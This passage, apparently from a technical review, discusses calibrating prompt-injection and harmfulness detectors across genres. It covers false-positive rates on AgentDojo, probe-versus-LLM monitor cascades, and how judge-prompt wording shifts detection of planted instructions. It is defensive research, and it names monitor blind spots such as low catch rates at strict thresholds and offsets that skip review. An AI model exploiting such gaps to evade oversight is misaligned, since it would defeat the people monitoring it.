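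Each genre also needs its own calibration set. Gao's formula requires at least 299 harmless prompts per genre for a 1% limit, or about 440 for 95% confidence that all four limits hold at once. Developers may never be able to collect that many for rare genres.

No known study has tested separate thresholds for math and code in a harmfulness detector. The nearest evidence comes from Sheltron's source token. Using it to mark tool outputs as tool results also cut the false-positive rate on AgentDojo from 28.6% to 10.6%. But when the false-positive rate was fixed at 1%, Liu found that this more specific label lowered the share of attacks caught on AgentDojo from 30.3% to 20.1%, though it slightly raised the share on τ-bench. Labelling the input shifted the detector's scores but did not reliably improve how well they ranked attacks above harmless inputs.

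A second check by a language model can correct false alarms that the first detector can't avoid. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes used about a million times less computation than language-model monitors of similar accuracy, but were weaker at strict thresholds. At a 1% false-positive rate, a probe caught about 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with about 55% for a prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Combining a probe with a language model worked better than either one alone across a range of computing budgets.

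Their system sent a prompt to the language model when the probe's score was near the median, then averaged the two results. This design could fail on math or code, because an offset can push the scores of harmless programs so far above the median that the system accepts them without the second check. Sending every flagged prompt for review, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues do, avoids this problem but takes more compute. In the invented example, if code makes up 10% of harmless traffic and the threshold comes from chat, the share of harmless prompts needing review rises from 5% to about 11%. Review also can't catch harmful prompts that the first detector passed.

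The reviewing model can also misfire on particular genres. Fomin tried several instructions for a Llama model acting as judge. Telling the model to act as a security analyst raised the share of planted instructions it caught to 93%, but the model also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset. With another wording, it flagged only 1.4% of harmless prompts overall but caught just 11% of the attacks. Developers who add a second check should therefore run the cross-genre test on the whole system, using the judge's exact instructions.
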